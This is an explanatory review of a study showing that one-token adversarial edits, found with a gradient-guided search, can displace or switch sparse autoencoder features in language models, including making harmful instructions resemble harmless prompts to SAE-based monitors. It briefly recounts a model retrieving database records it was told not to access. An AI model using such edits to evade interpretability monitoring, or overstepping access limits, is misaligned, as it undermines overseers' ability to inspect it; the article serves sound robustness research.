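# How small input changes alter sparse autoencoder features: the study by Li, Srinivas, Bhalla and Lakkaraju

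## What a robust feature in a sparse autoencoder would be

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts a language model's internal state into a short list of active features, drawn from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions. Researchers give each feature a label, such as "legal language" or "computer code", and read the labels of the active features as a description of what the model is representing at that point in a text. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain neural networks' behaviour from their internal workings.

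Such a description is not very useful if small edits to the text change it. If "legal language" disappears from the list when someone swaps one harmless word in a contract, the label probably does not fit the feature very well. In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) at Harvard University and Bosch Research searched for tiny edits that would change the active features. They found that a one-word edit was often enough to displace most of the list, even though the text seemed, by their checks, to mean the same to the model.

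### From hidden state to feature list

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model produces a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, h, which typically has a few thousand entries. Single units inside a model are hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes the obstacle as polysemanticity, which means that one neuron activates in several unrelated contexts. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of hidden states instead of its own neuron.

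The purpose of an SAE is to recover those directions. Its encoder multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a function φ that sets most of the results to zero:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The vector z has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and a feature is active when its entry is above zero. Both SAEs in the main experiments of Li and colleagues had about 131,000 features. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of the active features' directions:

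ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping the number of active features small. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic training loss as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z. A heavier penalty leaves fewer active features but makes the reconstruction worse. The loss has no term for keeping z stable when the text changes slightly. Li and colleagues point to this lack of a robustness objective when they suggest that related tools probably share the weakness.

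The function φ determines the cutoff that a feature's score must exceed for the feature to be active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a rank limit called TopK, which keeps the values of the k features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead used JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own threshold that the SAE learns in training. A score below the threshold becomes zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged.

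The TopK and JumpReLU cutoffs are unstable in somewhat different ways. Suppose TopK keeps the three highest scores, and the top four are 5.0, 4.2, 3.1 and 3.0. If an edit raises the fourth score to 3.2, the third feature switches off although its own score has not changed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also notes that TopK makes features depend on one another, while JumpReLU lets each be calculated independently. But JumpReLU's output still jumps at its threshold. If the threshold is 2, a score of 1.99 yields 0 and a score of 2.01 yields 2.01. Some switching near the cutoff is therefore part of the design, and an evaluation has to establish whether features switch much more than that.

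### Where labels come from and why people rely on them

Training produces features without names. The most direct way to name one, which Shu and colleagues call MaxAct, is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and summarise what they have in common. With millions of features this is too much work for people, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used a language model. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the SAE, showed the model 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, and asked for a short explanation. They then scored each explanation by testing how well a model could use it to tell activating texts from non-activating ones. They estimated the cost of labelling at $200 per million features.

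A label of this kind is a hypothesis based on a sample of examples. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the examples that activated a feature most strongly were often concise and specific but missed much of what else activated it. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths could produce labels too broad to be informative. Overly broad labels can still score well. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop", because it gave little weight to false positives.

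A harsher test of a label is to write new text that fits it and check whether the feature activates. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEExplainer* with the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. One label described coding syntax and web development, but the feature's value was zero on a sentence about wrapping a button in an HTML template. The feature responded strongly to text about the programming language Dart and its libraries, so a label can be wrong even when nobody has altered the input. Across the three models and two layers they examined, the default labels scored between 16 and 38 on generative accuracy, which measures how well a label guides a language model to write text that activates the feature. Labels from an explainer that He and colleagues had trained on activation feedback scored between 27 and 58.

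People nonetheless draw conclusions from labelled features, including important ones. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, count learned features such as those of SAEs among the main foundations of current interpretability tools, though they argue for a second look at neurons. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used SAE features as evidence in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In one case, an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search so broad that it returned the forbidden answer. No concerning features were active while the model wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the access was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and with privileged information became strongly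 active. A second tool, which describes hidden states in words, supported this reading of what happened after the answer appeared. But the inference that the access was an accident relies on features being inactive, so it requires features that reliably activate when their concept is present.

### Who might want to change the features

Li and colleagues take a distinction between cooperative and adversarial contexts from Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In a cooperative context, the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing. The standard case is a team debugging its own model. In an adversarial context, their interests conflict, as when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to contest the refusal as discriminatory. The bank can foresee that the applicant may use the explanation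 against it, so it has little incentive to give a true one. Many different explanations can fit the same decision, so the bank can pick one that suits it.

The SAE case and the loan case have different adversaries. In the loan case, the adversary is the bank, which supplies the explanation and has something to hide. In Li and colleagues' first example, the adversary is a user who words a prompt so that the SAE's reading of it looks harmless, and the company that runs the SAE may be entirely honest. The user controls only the text, and so has less freedom than the bank, which can choose among explanation methods. But text is the part of the system that outsiders can reach most easily.

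Their other reason for testing robustness applies even when nobody is attacking the model. If small variations make unrelated texts produce similar feature lists, researchers will have difficulty assigning exact labels.

The study's May 2025 preprint stated that small edits could manipulate the features "without notably affecting the outputs of the base LLMs themselves". The group revised and retitled the work in January 2026, and it appeared that March in the proceedings of the EACL computational linguistics conference in Rabat. The published abstract of *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) claims instead that the edits leave the language model's *activations* nearly unchanged. This claim points much more strongly to the SAE as the source of the problem. A model can write much the same sentence from quite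 different activations, the hidden states that the SAE receives as input, so similar outputs don't show that the SAE's input stayed the same. If the activations barely move and the feature list changes completely, the SAE has magnified a small difference. The published version also softens the preprint's practical conclusion, that SAE features may be ill-suited to monitoring and oversight, by adding the condition "without further denoising or postprocessing".

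### Two ways for features to go wrong

To define robustness, Li and colleagues imagine an ideal map, f_c, that takes any text x to a list of the concepts it really contains and their strengths. Call that list c, and call the SAE's feature vector for the same text z. A good SAE would keep the two in step. With d_c as the distance between two concept lists and d_z as the distance between two feature vectors, there are two kinds of violation:

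- Similar meaning, different features: d_c(c₁, c₁′) < ε_c, yet d_z(z₁, z₁′) > δ_z.
- Different meaning, similar features: d_c(c₁, c₂) > δ_c, yet d_z(z₁, z₂) < ε_z.

The Greek letters are thresholds the evaluator chooses for "very similar" and "unrelated". For someone reading labels, the first violation can mean that a concept is in the text but its feature is inactive. The second can mean that a feature is active on a text that has nothing to do with its label.

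Both conditions are needed, because stability alone is easy to achieve. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in some of their SAEs. A dead feature never changes when the input is edited, but it carries no information. For the same reason, Li and colleagues restrict their tests to SAEs that can clearly distinguish unrelated texts.

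Nobody can compute the ideal map. Earlier evaluations got around this by fixing a few concepts in advance and training classifiers to detect them. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid a predefined list, so they move the question from concepts to text. They measure the difference between two texts by edit distance, d_x, the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one into the other. The two violations then become two search problems:

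- Find the x₁′ that maximises d_z(z₁, z₁′), subject to d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε_x.
- Find the x₂ that minimises d_z(z₁, z₂), subject to d_x(x₁, x₂) ≥ δ_x.

The first describes an untargeted change, in which the edit may move the features anywhere far from where they started. For the second, Li and colleagues use a targeted change in their experiments. They pick an unrelated text x₂ beforehand and look for a small edit to x₁ that brings its features close to those of x₂. They call this equivalent to the second problem, but it is a narrower search because the edited text has to stay near x₁. Any success still counts as a violation, because the edited text remains far from x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are 20 edits apart, changing one token of x₁ leaves it at least 19 edits from x₂.

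The first problem is to find a maximum. A 20-token sentence, in a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, has about 2.5 million possible single-token replacements. One of them may change the feature list drastically while nearly all the others leave it unchanged. An adversary needs only that one replacement, but a researcher who wants to know how a feature behaves on ordinary text needs an average over natural rewordings. Later work on feature sensitivity estimates this average.

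### Counting shared features

When the aim is to change the whole list, which Li and colleagues call the population level, distance depends on how many of the top features two texts share. Write I_k(z) for the set of the k most active features in z. The distance is

d_z(z_i, z_j) = 1 − |I_k(z_i) ∩ I_k(z_j)| / k

and the fraction on the right is the concept overlap. A made-up case with k = 5 shows how it works, with each number standing for a feature:

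| Text | Five most active features |
|---|---|
| Original, x₁ | 3, 17, 42, 88, 105 |
| Edited, x₁′ | 17, 42, 230, 311, 402 |
| Unrelated target, x₂ | 17, 230, 311, 402, 560 |

The original and the edited text share features 17 and 42, so their overlap is 2/5, or 0.4, and their distance is 0.6. The edit raises overlap with the target from 1/5 to 4/5. It is fairly effective as an untargeted change and very effective as a targeted one.

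At the individual level, the distance is 1 if one chosen feature has switched on or off, and 0 if it has not.

Concept overlap ignores how strongly a feature is active and treats all features as equally different from one another. Replacing "Islamic buildings" with "mosques" on the list lowers the overlap as much as replacing it with "image-processing code" would. A fall in overlap therefore shows that the list has changed, but someone has to read the labels to see whether its meaning has changed as much.

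### Does edit distance track meaning?

Swapping concepts for text works only if small edits make small differences to meaning. Li and colleagues state this as an assumption that f_c is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that for some positive constants L₁ and L₂, and for all texts,

L₁ · d_x(x_i, x_j) ≤ d_c(f_c(x_i), f_c(x_j)) ≤ L₂ · d_x(x_i, x_j)

The right-hand side of the inequality limits how far a few edits can move a text's meaning, and the left-hand side sets a minimum distance that many edits must move it. Li and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that small changes to a text usually shift its meaning slightly and gradually. That is reasonable as a claim about what usually happens, but the inequality covers all texts, and both sides of it have problems.

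Inserting "not" before "safe" in "The medicine is safe for children" reverses the advice with an edit distance of only 1. This does not refute the upper bound. Two different texts always have an edit distance of at least 1, so if concept distances can never exceed some maximum D, setting L₂ = D satisfies the inequality for every pair. But the argument needs a small L₂, because a constant as large as D guarantees nothing about similarity. If concept distances run from 0 to 1 and anything below 0.1 counts as very similar, the bound guarantees that every one-token edit preserves meaning only if L₂ is below 0.1. If "not" moves the medicine sentence by 0.8, L₂ has to be at least 0.8.

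Paraphrases break the lower bound. "The committee postponed the vote because few members came" and "Owing to poor attendance, the panel put off its ballot" share hardly any tokens but mean nearly the same thing. If two different texts have exactly the same meaning, their concept distance is 0 and no positive L₁ satisfies the bound. The definition of the violations has the same problem, because it uses the inverse of f_c to recover a text from a concept list, and paraphrases share the same list.

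The problem damages the theory more than the experiments. The experiments hardly use the lower bound, because Li and colleagues chose their unrelated pairs by topic, for instance a sentence on art and a sentence on science, rather than inferring a difference in meaning from a large edit distance. But the experiments do depend on the edits found by the search leaving the meaning of x₁ mostly intact. No general inequality can guarantee this. Inserting "not", for example, is a small edit that changes the meaning, and an SAE's features should change in response. The edits themselves therefore need to be checked.

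Even an edit that preserves the original meaning may justify some change in the features. If someone adds an unrelated technical term to the end of a sentence about architecture, a good SAE should represent the new term, and under a TopK cutoff each feature that enters the top k replaces another. With k = 50 and three new features, the overlap would fall to 47/50, or 0.94. That drop would not be concerning, but losing most of the original features would be hard to explain by one added word.

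## What changing one word does to the features

The published experiments used three open language models, each paired with publicly available sparse autoencoders. Meta's Llama3-8B was paired with a TopK SAE. The SAEs for Google's Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a suite of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Lieberum and colleagues listed the robustness of claims about feature interpretability among the open problems for users of the suite.

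Li and colleagues took pairs of texts from four datasets. In each pair, one text is the original to be edited and the other is an unrelated text that serves as the target:

| Dataset | Original | Unrelated text | Usual length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful instruction | Harmless prompt | 10–20 |
| AG News | Business headline | Sports headline | 5–10 |
| SST2 | Positive sentence | Negative sentence | 10–20 |
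| Art & Science | Sentence on art or the humanities | Sentence on science or technology | 20–30 |

For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, Li et al. kept 200 pairs of texts with a concept overlap (the share of top features in common) below 30%, or below 35% for Gemma2-2B. This limited the test to pairs that the SAE already represented with mostly different top features. Different SAEs were also tested on somewhat different texts, so small differences between models are not very informative.

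Each edit changed a single token. For a text of n tokens, Li and colleagues ran n + 1 searches, one to replace each token and one to add a token at the end, and averaged the results.

Li et al. added a fixed prompt, "The previous sentence is about", after the edited text and read the features at the prompt's last token. A hidden state contains information about both the next token and the meaning of the text so far. The prompt makes the two coincide, because the model has to predict the text's topic. But the features are then read at only one position, where the model is about to predict a topic. An edit that changes the expected topic could change many features there, while a monitor that read every token of the text might still detect the original features at other tokens.

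### How the search finds an edit

Trying every token in the vocabulary at every position would take too long, so Li and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had developed to find prompts that make language models produce harmful output. The search first calculates gradients, which estimate how the features would respond to a change at a given position, and uses them to list promising tokens. It then puts these tokens into the text, scores each by its actual effect on the features, and keeps the best one for the next round.

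Concept overlap is a count of shared features, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The method therefore computes gradients from a smooth substitute and uses the overlap itself to score the candidates and choose the best one.

The search can miss the most damaging token, and Li and colleagues expected more computing power to produce stronger effects. Averaging over positions also understates what an adversary could do by choosing the most effective position. As estimates for text that nobody has tampered with, however, the results are far too high, because the search picked each token for the damage it did.

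### Changing the whole list

The main results are for layer 30 of Gemma2-9B on AdvBench. Targeted edits nearly doubled the feature overlap between the harmful instruction and the harmless prompt. Untargeted edits reduced the overlap with the original from 100% to about 20–30%. Unrelated pairs started below 30%, so an edited instruction shared about as few features with its original as with a text on another subject.

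The May 2025 preprint tested Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B on two of the four datasets and reported the results as relative percentage changes. Its largest targeted result was +74.5%, for Llama3-8B on Art & Science. In the layer that produced this result, the overlap rose from 32.4% to 56.5%, or about 24 percentage points.

The untargeted changes on Art & Science were between −80% and −89%. They start from an overlap of 100%, so they convert directly into the share of features that survived. The table gives all the preprint's Art & Science results as overlaps:

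| Edit | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one token appended | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 14.5% |
| Untargeted, one token replaced | 100% → 15.4% | 100% → 20.2% |
| Targeted, three tokens appended | 32.4% → 56.5% | 30.1% → 50.8% |
| Targeted, one token replaced | 32.4% → 41.9% | 30.1% → 39.7% |

Untargeted edits were more effective than targeted ones. Li and colleagues explain that suppressing dominant features is generally easier than producing a specific set of new ones.

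Appending was also more effective than replacing. Part of the gap in the targeted rows could come from the extra tokens, since Li and colleagues allowed three tokens only in this setting. But on AG News, where every edit was a single token, appending still raised Llama3-8B's targeted overlap by 64.5% in relative terms, compared with 26.3% for replacing. Li and colleagues suggest that recent tokens influence the hidden state more, and an appended token comes directly before the prompt.

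In the targeted setting, replacing one token raised the overlap much less in the preprint than in the published version, where it nearly doubled. The two figures come from different datasets, and the published version excluded pairs with a high starting overlap, which makes a large relative rise easier to achieve. The untargeted results are more consistent, with one token displacing at least about 70% of the list in both versions.

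### Switching single features on and off

At the individual level, the search tries to switch one chosen feature on or off. In the published version's targeted tests, Li and colleagues chose five features that were active on one text of the pair and inactive on the other. The edits switched on over 60% of the features that were inactive on the original text and switched off about 90% of those that were active. The preprint's rates on Art & Science were similar, at 56–63% and 82–91%. All these features were known to be able to switch, because they already differed between the two texts.

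The untargeted tests instead used the features that were most and least active on the original text. No edit in either version switched on any of the least active features. On Art & Science, the preprint's edits switched off only 23–34% of the most active features.

This second result affects how to read the population-level figures. If most of the strongest features stayed active even when a search targeted each one alone, the features that disappeared from the list were probably mostly weaker ones. Concept overlap ignores how active each feature is, so an overlap of 11% doesn't necessarily mean that the features lost made up 89% of the total activation.

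Li and colleagues could not switch on any of the least active features, and they attribute this to dead features, which no input activates. Other work gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead features in JumpReLU SAEs of the same width on the same Gemma2-9B model. Gao and colleagues found that an extra term in the training loss removed almost all dead features from TopK SAEs.

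However, a few dead features might be enough. If only 0.1% of a dictionary of 131,000 features were dead, there would still be 131 of them, and they could well be overrepresented in the test, which picked the features with the lowest activation.

A score far below the cutoff would also explain the failure. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits a feature's score into a constant shift and a part that varies with the text. A feature is dead if its shift is so low that the varying part can never lift the score above the cutoff. Similarly, a working feature's score on one text may be so low that no one-token edit can raise it above the cutoff, even though a different text would easily activate the feature.

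Li and colleagues' examples fit this account fairly well. The features that their edits switched on had started at ranks of about 8,000 to 18,000, far outside the active list but within the top seventh of a dictionary of 131,000. Ranks can exaggerate how far a feature is from becoming active, since thousands of features may have nearly equal scores just below the cutoff. Researchers could test the two explanations directly by running a large body of ordinary text through the SAE and checking whether the features that the edits failed to switch on ever become active.

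### Does the edited text still mean the same?

One published example starts with the business headline "Federated sales decline in August". Replacing "sales" with "defenses" raised the headline's overlap with an unrelated sports headline from 27.1% to 61.3%.

The edit distance is 1, but the meaning has changed a good deal. "Sales" marked the headline as business news. "Defenses" is common in sports reports, and a reader who didn't know that Federated was a department-store company could take the new version for a story about a league. An SAE that represents the edited headline as more like sports is therefore at least partly right. The example doesn't include a comparison with two real sports headlines about different events. If such pairs usually share about 60% of their features, the SAE has only reclassified an ambiguous headline, but if they share only 35%, the edit has made the headlines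 match more closely than a shared subject would justify.

Some of the preprint's targeted edits have the same problem. To move a sentence about Islamic architecture towards one about autonomous vehicles, the search appended "UAV AMC algorithms". UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle, so the edit added some of the target's subject matter to the original sentence.

The headline "California Official Rules on Gay Marriage" is a better example for Li and colleagues' case. Appending "hopefully" raised its overlap with an unrelated headline from 0.27 to 0.62. The word adds an attitude but no new subject, so a good description of the text probably should not become so much more like that of an unrelated story.

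The untargeted edits are mostly stranger. One search appended "setImageBitmap", a name from computer code, to a sentence about philosophical scepticism. Another replaced the second half of "Feminist" with a string of brackets and a slash, which left an overlap of 0.10 with the original sentence. With a Korean word at the end, an English headline about a Peruvian rebel leader had an overlap of 0.14 with the original.

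A human reader would ignore such fragments and still understand most of the sentence. But a language model may reasonably treat them as a sign that the text has turned into code or another language, and features for code or Korean should then become active. This may be why the surviving overlap on Art & Science, 10.9% for Llama3-8B, was so much lower than the 32.4% overlap between an art sentence and a science sentence. All the texts ended with the same prompt, which probably gave even unrelated texts some features in common. An edit that makes the text look corrupted could remove those shared features too. The drop would then reflect a change in the apparent kind of text as well as in its topic.

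### A feature that was active on "hurled"

Li and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from features with seemingly clear labels on Neuronpedia, the public catalogue of SAE features. For each feature, they took the sentence that activated it most strongly and searched for a one-word change that would switch it off. They measured each feature at the words where Neuronpedia recorded high activation, so these tests did not need the added prompt.

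One feature was active on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". The sentence that activated it most strongly was about a man who, though "stabbed several times", got hold of a radio and hurled it against a post. When the search replaced "several" with "Mesozoic", the feature was no longer active on "hurled", although the action described was the same. In these models, the hidden state at each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the change gave the SAE a different vector at "hurled".

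Part of the problem may be that the label is too narrow. In the unedited sentence, the feature was also highly active on "radio" and "post", which are not verbs of movement. It may represent something broader, such as an account of a violent struggle, which the phrase "stabbed Mesozoic times" makes less coherent. If so, the feature's response to the edit makes sense.

That explanation works less well for the second feature, which was active on common verbs such as "was", "has" and "is". Its top sentence, about a study of diet and blood fats, ended with "was studied". Replacing an earlier "the" with "rawDesc", another fragment of code, switched the feature off at "was", although "was" was still the main verb.

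Li and colleagues selected these successful cases as illustrations, so the cases don't give a success rate for well-labelled features in general. But ordinary switching near the cutoff is an unlikely explanation for them. Each sentence was the strongest example of its feature in the text collection, so the feature's activation should have had to drop a lot before the feature became inactive.

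## Whether the autoencoder or the language model is fragile

An SAE receives text only through the language model's hidden states, so an unstable feature list could originate in either of them. Li and colleagues blame the SAE, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

- A one-word edit changes most of the active features.
- The same edit hardly changes what the text means to the language model.
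- The SAE must therefore have produced most of the change.

Untargeted edits change the features greatly, leaving only about 10–30% of the original list. Showing that the meaning stayed the same for the model is harder, and the two versions of the study test this with different experiments.

### Asking the model what the sentence was about

In the preprint's test, the language model continued from the prompt that already followed every text, "The previous sentence is about". It did this with and without the edit, which produced two summaries. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, judged whether both focused on the same main topic. Li and colleagues repeated this five times per edit and took the majority verdict. They tested 100 successful edits of each type and length, and the judge found no significant difference for 93–100% of them. When they labelled 100 pairs of summaries by hand, their labels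 matched the judge's in 98 cases.

"The same main topic" is a loose standard. In one example, the search appended "Radiation-LTE regulatory" to a sentence about a painter of surreal dreamscapes. The model's summary changed from describing the artist's paintings to giving the artist's year of birth, and GPT-4.1-mini fairly judged that the topic was still the same. But a feature list describes much more than the topic, and some of it could rightly change between two such summaries.

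The high pass rate was also partly a result of the study's design. Li and colleagues used this same test to decide how many tokens an edit could add, so they chose edit sizes that left most summaries intact. Even so, GPT-4.1-mini found a change of topic in some cases. After a search added "differential geometryDegrees" to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, Gemma2-9B summarised the sentence as being about the geometry of curves and surfaces. In that case, features for mathematics would have accurately described the model's state.

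A bigger problem is that the summary doesn't test the hidden state that the SAE received, which belongs to the prompt's last token, "about". At that token the model predicts only the next word, which is "the" in all the sample summaries in the preprint's appendix, whatever the topic. The model predicts each later word with access to the whole text, including the unchanged words of the original sentence, so it could still summarize the text correctly even if its hidden state at "about" had changed a great deal.

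*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports a similar gap between outputs and features in compressed models. Its experiments kept the SAE fixed and changed only the language model's weights, so the changes in the features had to come from the model. As the title indicates, this damage may not show up in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

### Testing the hidden state with probes

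For the published version, Li and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states to detect one labelled concept, such as positive sentiment. Every probe was at least 90% accurate, and the researchers ran each one on 600 edited texts. After the edits, the probes missed their concept 0 to 4.5 percentage points more often, or at most about 27 extra misses per probe.

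This is better evidence than the summaries because a probe works on the hidden state directly. But a probe reduces the hidden state to a single number,

p = w · h + b

and gives a positive answer if p is above a threshold. If an edit moves the hidden state by Δh, the score changes by w · Δh. Any movement at right angles to w leaves the score exactly where it was, however long the movement is. In a space with d dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has only about 1/√d of its length along w. Llama3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the fraction is about 1/64. Edits don't move h in random directions, but the calculation shows how much movement a single probe can fail to register.

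A yes-or-no answer hides some of the movement along w too. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, worked this out for linear classifiers that take SAE features as their input. Let m₀ be the classifier's original margin, which is how far its score lies on the correct side of the threshold, and let E be the average amount that a set of changes to the prompt takes away. The average margin that remains is

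m = m₀ − E

and it stays positive as long as E is smaller than m₀. If a probe's threshold is 0 and an edit lowers a text's score from 8 to 1, the probe still gives the right answer with only an eighth of its margin left. A miss rate doesn't register that loss.

Broad properties can also stay the same when the content changes a lot. "A moving film about a divorce" and "a moving film about a bank robbery" are both positive, so a sentiment probe should treat them alike, even though a good feature list should distinguish them. The probe results therefore support only the fairly narrow conclusion that the properties the probes detect mostly remained in the hidden state.

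The results also don't show that probes are more robust than SAE features. The search chose every token for its effect on the features, not to fool the probes that then classified the texts. A fair test would start with a concept that has both an accurate probe and a well-labelled feature, and with texts on which both detect it. Researchers would run one search against the feature and another against the probe, with the same number of candidate tokens and rounds, and compare how often each succeeded. They could also test each set of edits on the other detector. If the searches often switched off the feature but rarely fooled the probe, the concept would still be present in the hidden state and the feature would be the less reliable way to detect it.

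Comparing one feature with one probe might also shrink the apparent gap, because the preprint's search usually failed to switch off a single strongly active feature.

### How far the hidden state moved

An SAE is a fixed function, so the same hidden state h always gives the same features. If the features change, h has changed, and whether the SAE or the language model is fragile depends on how far h moved and in which directions.

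Li and colleagues claim in the published abstract that the edits do not notably affect the language model's activations. Later work has started to repeat this as settled. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), for instance, describes the edits as working "without materially changing the underlying language-model activations". But neither version of the study reports the distance between the hidden states before and after an edit. To explain why untargeted edits work better in deeper layers, Li and colleagues write in an appendix that "minor input perturbations can lead to disproportionate changes in model activations", which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

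The search method is another reason to expect h to move. In the untargeted setting, the gradients point towards tokens that make the features' scores less similar to the original ones, as measured by the cosine between the two sets of scores. These are the scores before any cutoff, s = W_enc h + b_enc, so

Δs = W_enc Δh

and the scores can change only if h does. The search therefore looks for tokens that move the hidden state, at least along the directions that the SAE measures. The cutoff matters only afterwards, when the search picks the best candidate.

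The same equation gives a minimum for the movement. If w_j is the row of encoder weights for feature j, its score can change by at most the length of w_j times the length of Δh. Rearranged, this is

‖Δh‖ ≥ |Δs_j| / ‖w_j‖

If a feature's score falls by 6 and its weight vector has length 1.5, the hidden state must have moved by at least 4. Li and colleagues could calculate this bound from their existing data, but measuring this movement directly would be just as easy.

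Any such distance has to be compared with a baseline. A movement of 4 is small if the hidden states of unrelated sentences are usually 100 apart, but large if they are usually 5 apart. If an edited sentence's hidden state stayed as close to the original's as an ordinary rewording's does, but the edited sentence shared no more features with the original than an unrelated sentence does, the SAE would have magnified a small difference. If the hidden state had instead moved about as far away as an unrelated sentence's, a different list of features would be correct.

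The direction of a change in the hidden state matters because the language model may make little use of some parts of that state. To test this, researchers could run the model on the original text, replace the hidden state at "about" with the one from the edited text, and compare the probabilities of all possible next words before and after the replacement. If the probabilities hardly changed, the features would have responded to a difference that had little effect on the model's prediction.

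### What a cutoff can do with a small movement

A small movement can have a large effect on the features if several scores lie close to the cutoff. Take a TopK SAE with k = 2 and three features:

| Feature | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| B | 3.02 | 2.99 |
| C | 3.00 | 3.03 |

A and B are active before the edit, and A and C after it. The overlap halves although no score moved by more than 0.03. C's value jumps from 0 to 3.03, about a hundred times the change in its score. It would be fair to attribute a change like this to the SAE, because the hidden state may have barely changed.

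Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found something similar in real TopK SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. The experiments changed the model's internal state rather than its text, setting one active feature to zero at one layer and recording how the next layer's features responded. In 74–89% of cases, some features crossed the cutoff, and the typical crossing feature's value changed 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as its score. In those cases, the crossing features accounted on average for 73–84% of the total change, measured in squared values.

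For comparison, Li ran the same test on SAEs that keep every positive score, so their features increase gradually from zero instead of jumping at a cutoff. At least one feature switched on or off in 69% of cases, but the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the change. Much of the instability in the TopK SAEs therefore came from how they select features.

Cutoffs could well explain why many of the weaker features disappeared in Li and colleagues' experiments, but they can't explain how an edit took one feature from rank 3 to rank 7,949. Feature B in the table lost one place to a close competitor, whereas almost 8,000 features had to overtake this one. Either its score dropped to the level of thousands of inactive features, or thousands of other scores rose above it. Both require the hidden state to move much further than it does in the toy case.

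Ranks exaggerate distances among the inactive features, but a drop from third place to below the cutoff is still usually a large change. Ordinary rewording rarely causes such a drop, at least in the GPT-2 SAEs that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. The features furthest above the cutoff had an average rank of 10 in the original text and 13 in the paraphrase.

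### Edits that carry over to another model

Li and colleagues also tested whether an adversary could reuse texts edited for one language model on the other. On Art & Science, appending a single token reduced the overlap with the original by 89.1% in Llama3-8B, and the same edited texts reduced it by 45.3% in Gemma2-9B. For targeted edits, the relative rise in overlap was 74.5% in Llama3-8B and 49.2% in Gemma2-9B.

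The two SAEs belong to different language models and use different kinds of cutoff, so the part of the effect that carries over, about half in the untargeted case, can't depend on the exact weights of one SAE. A plausible explanation is that a stray fragment of code changes how almost any language model represents a sentence, which in turn changes the features. But SAEs may also share a weakness to the same tokens. The preprint doesn't report, beside its transfer results, how much a random token in the same place reduces the overlap. If random tokens also reduced it by about 45%, the edits that carried over would be no more disruptive than random ones.

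### Results by layer

Both language models have SAEs at several depths, and the preprint repeated the appending experiments on some of them. The table gives the overlaps on Art & Science, with the untargeted results converted from percentage changes:

| Model and layer | With target, before edit | With target, after targeted edit | With original, after untargeted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, layer 10 of 32 | 41.7% | 57.9% | 18.3% |
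| Llama3-8B, layer 20 | 32.4% | 56.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama3-8B, layer 30 | 21.4% | 51.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, layer 10 of 42 | 47.2% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, layer 20 | 36.1% | 57.9% | 17.0% |
| Gemma2-9B, layer 30 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemma2-9B, layer 40 | 15.7% | 39.1% | 6.3% |

In deeper layers, targeted edits ended with less overlap with the target, while untargeted edits displaced more of the original features. Li and colleagues suggest that deeper layers represent text in a more abstract and distributed way, so a few added tokens can't easily steer the model towards a fixed set of features. Disrupting the existing features takes less precision. They conclude that the trend in the targeted results probably comes from changes in the language model's representations rather than from properties of the SAEs.

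That seems right, and something similar may also be true of the untargeted edits. At deeper layers, any two texts share fewer features, as the "before edit" column shows. At every layer in the table, the overlap left after an untargeted edit was about a third to a half of the overlap between unrelated texts. The deeper SAEs may therefore be no more fragile than the others. Their lists may just have fewer features that are active on almost any text.

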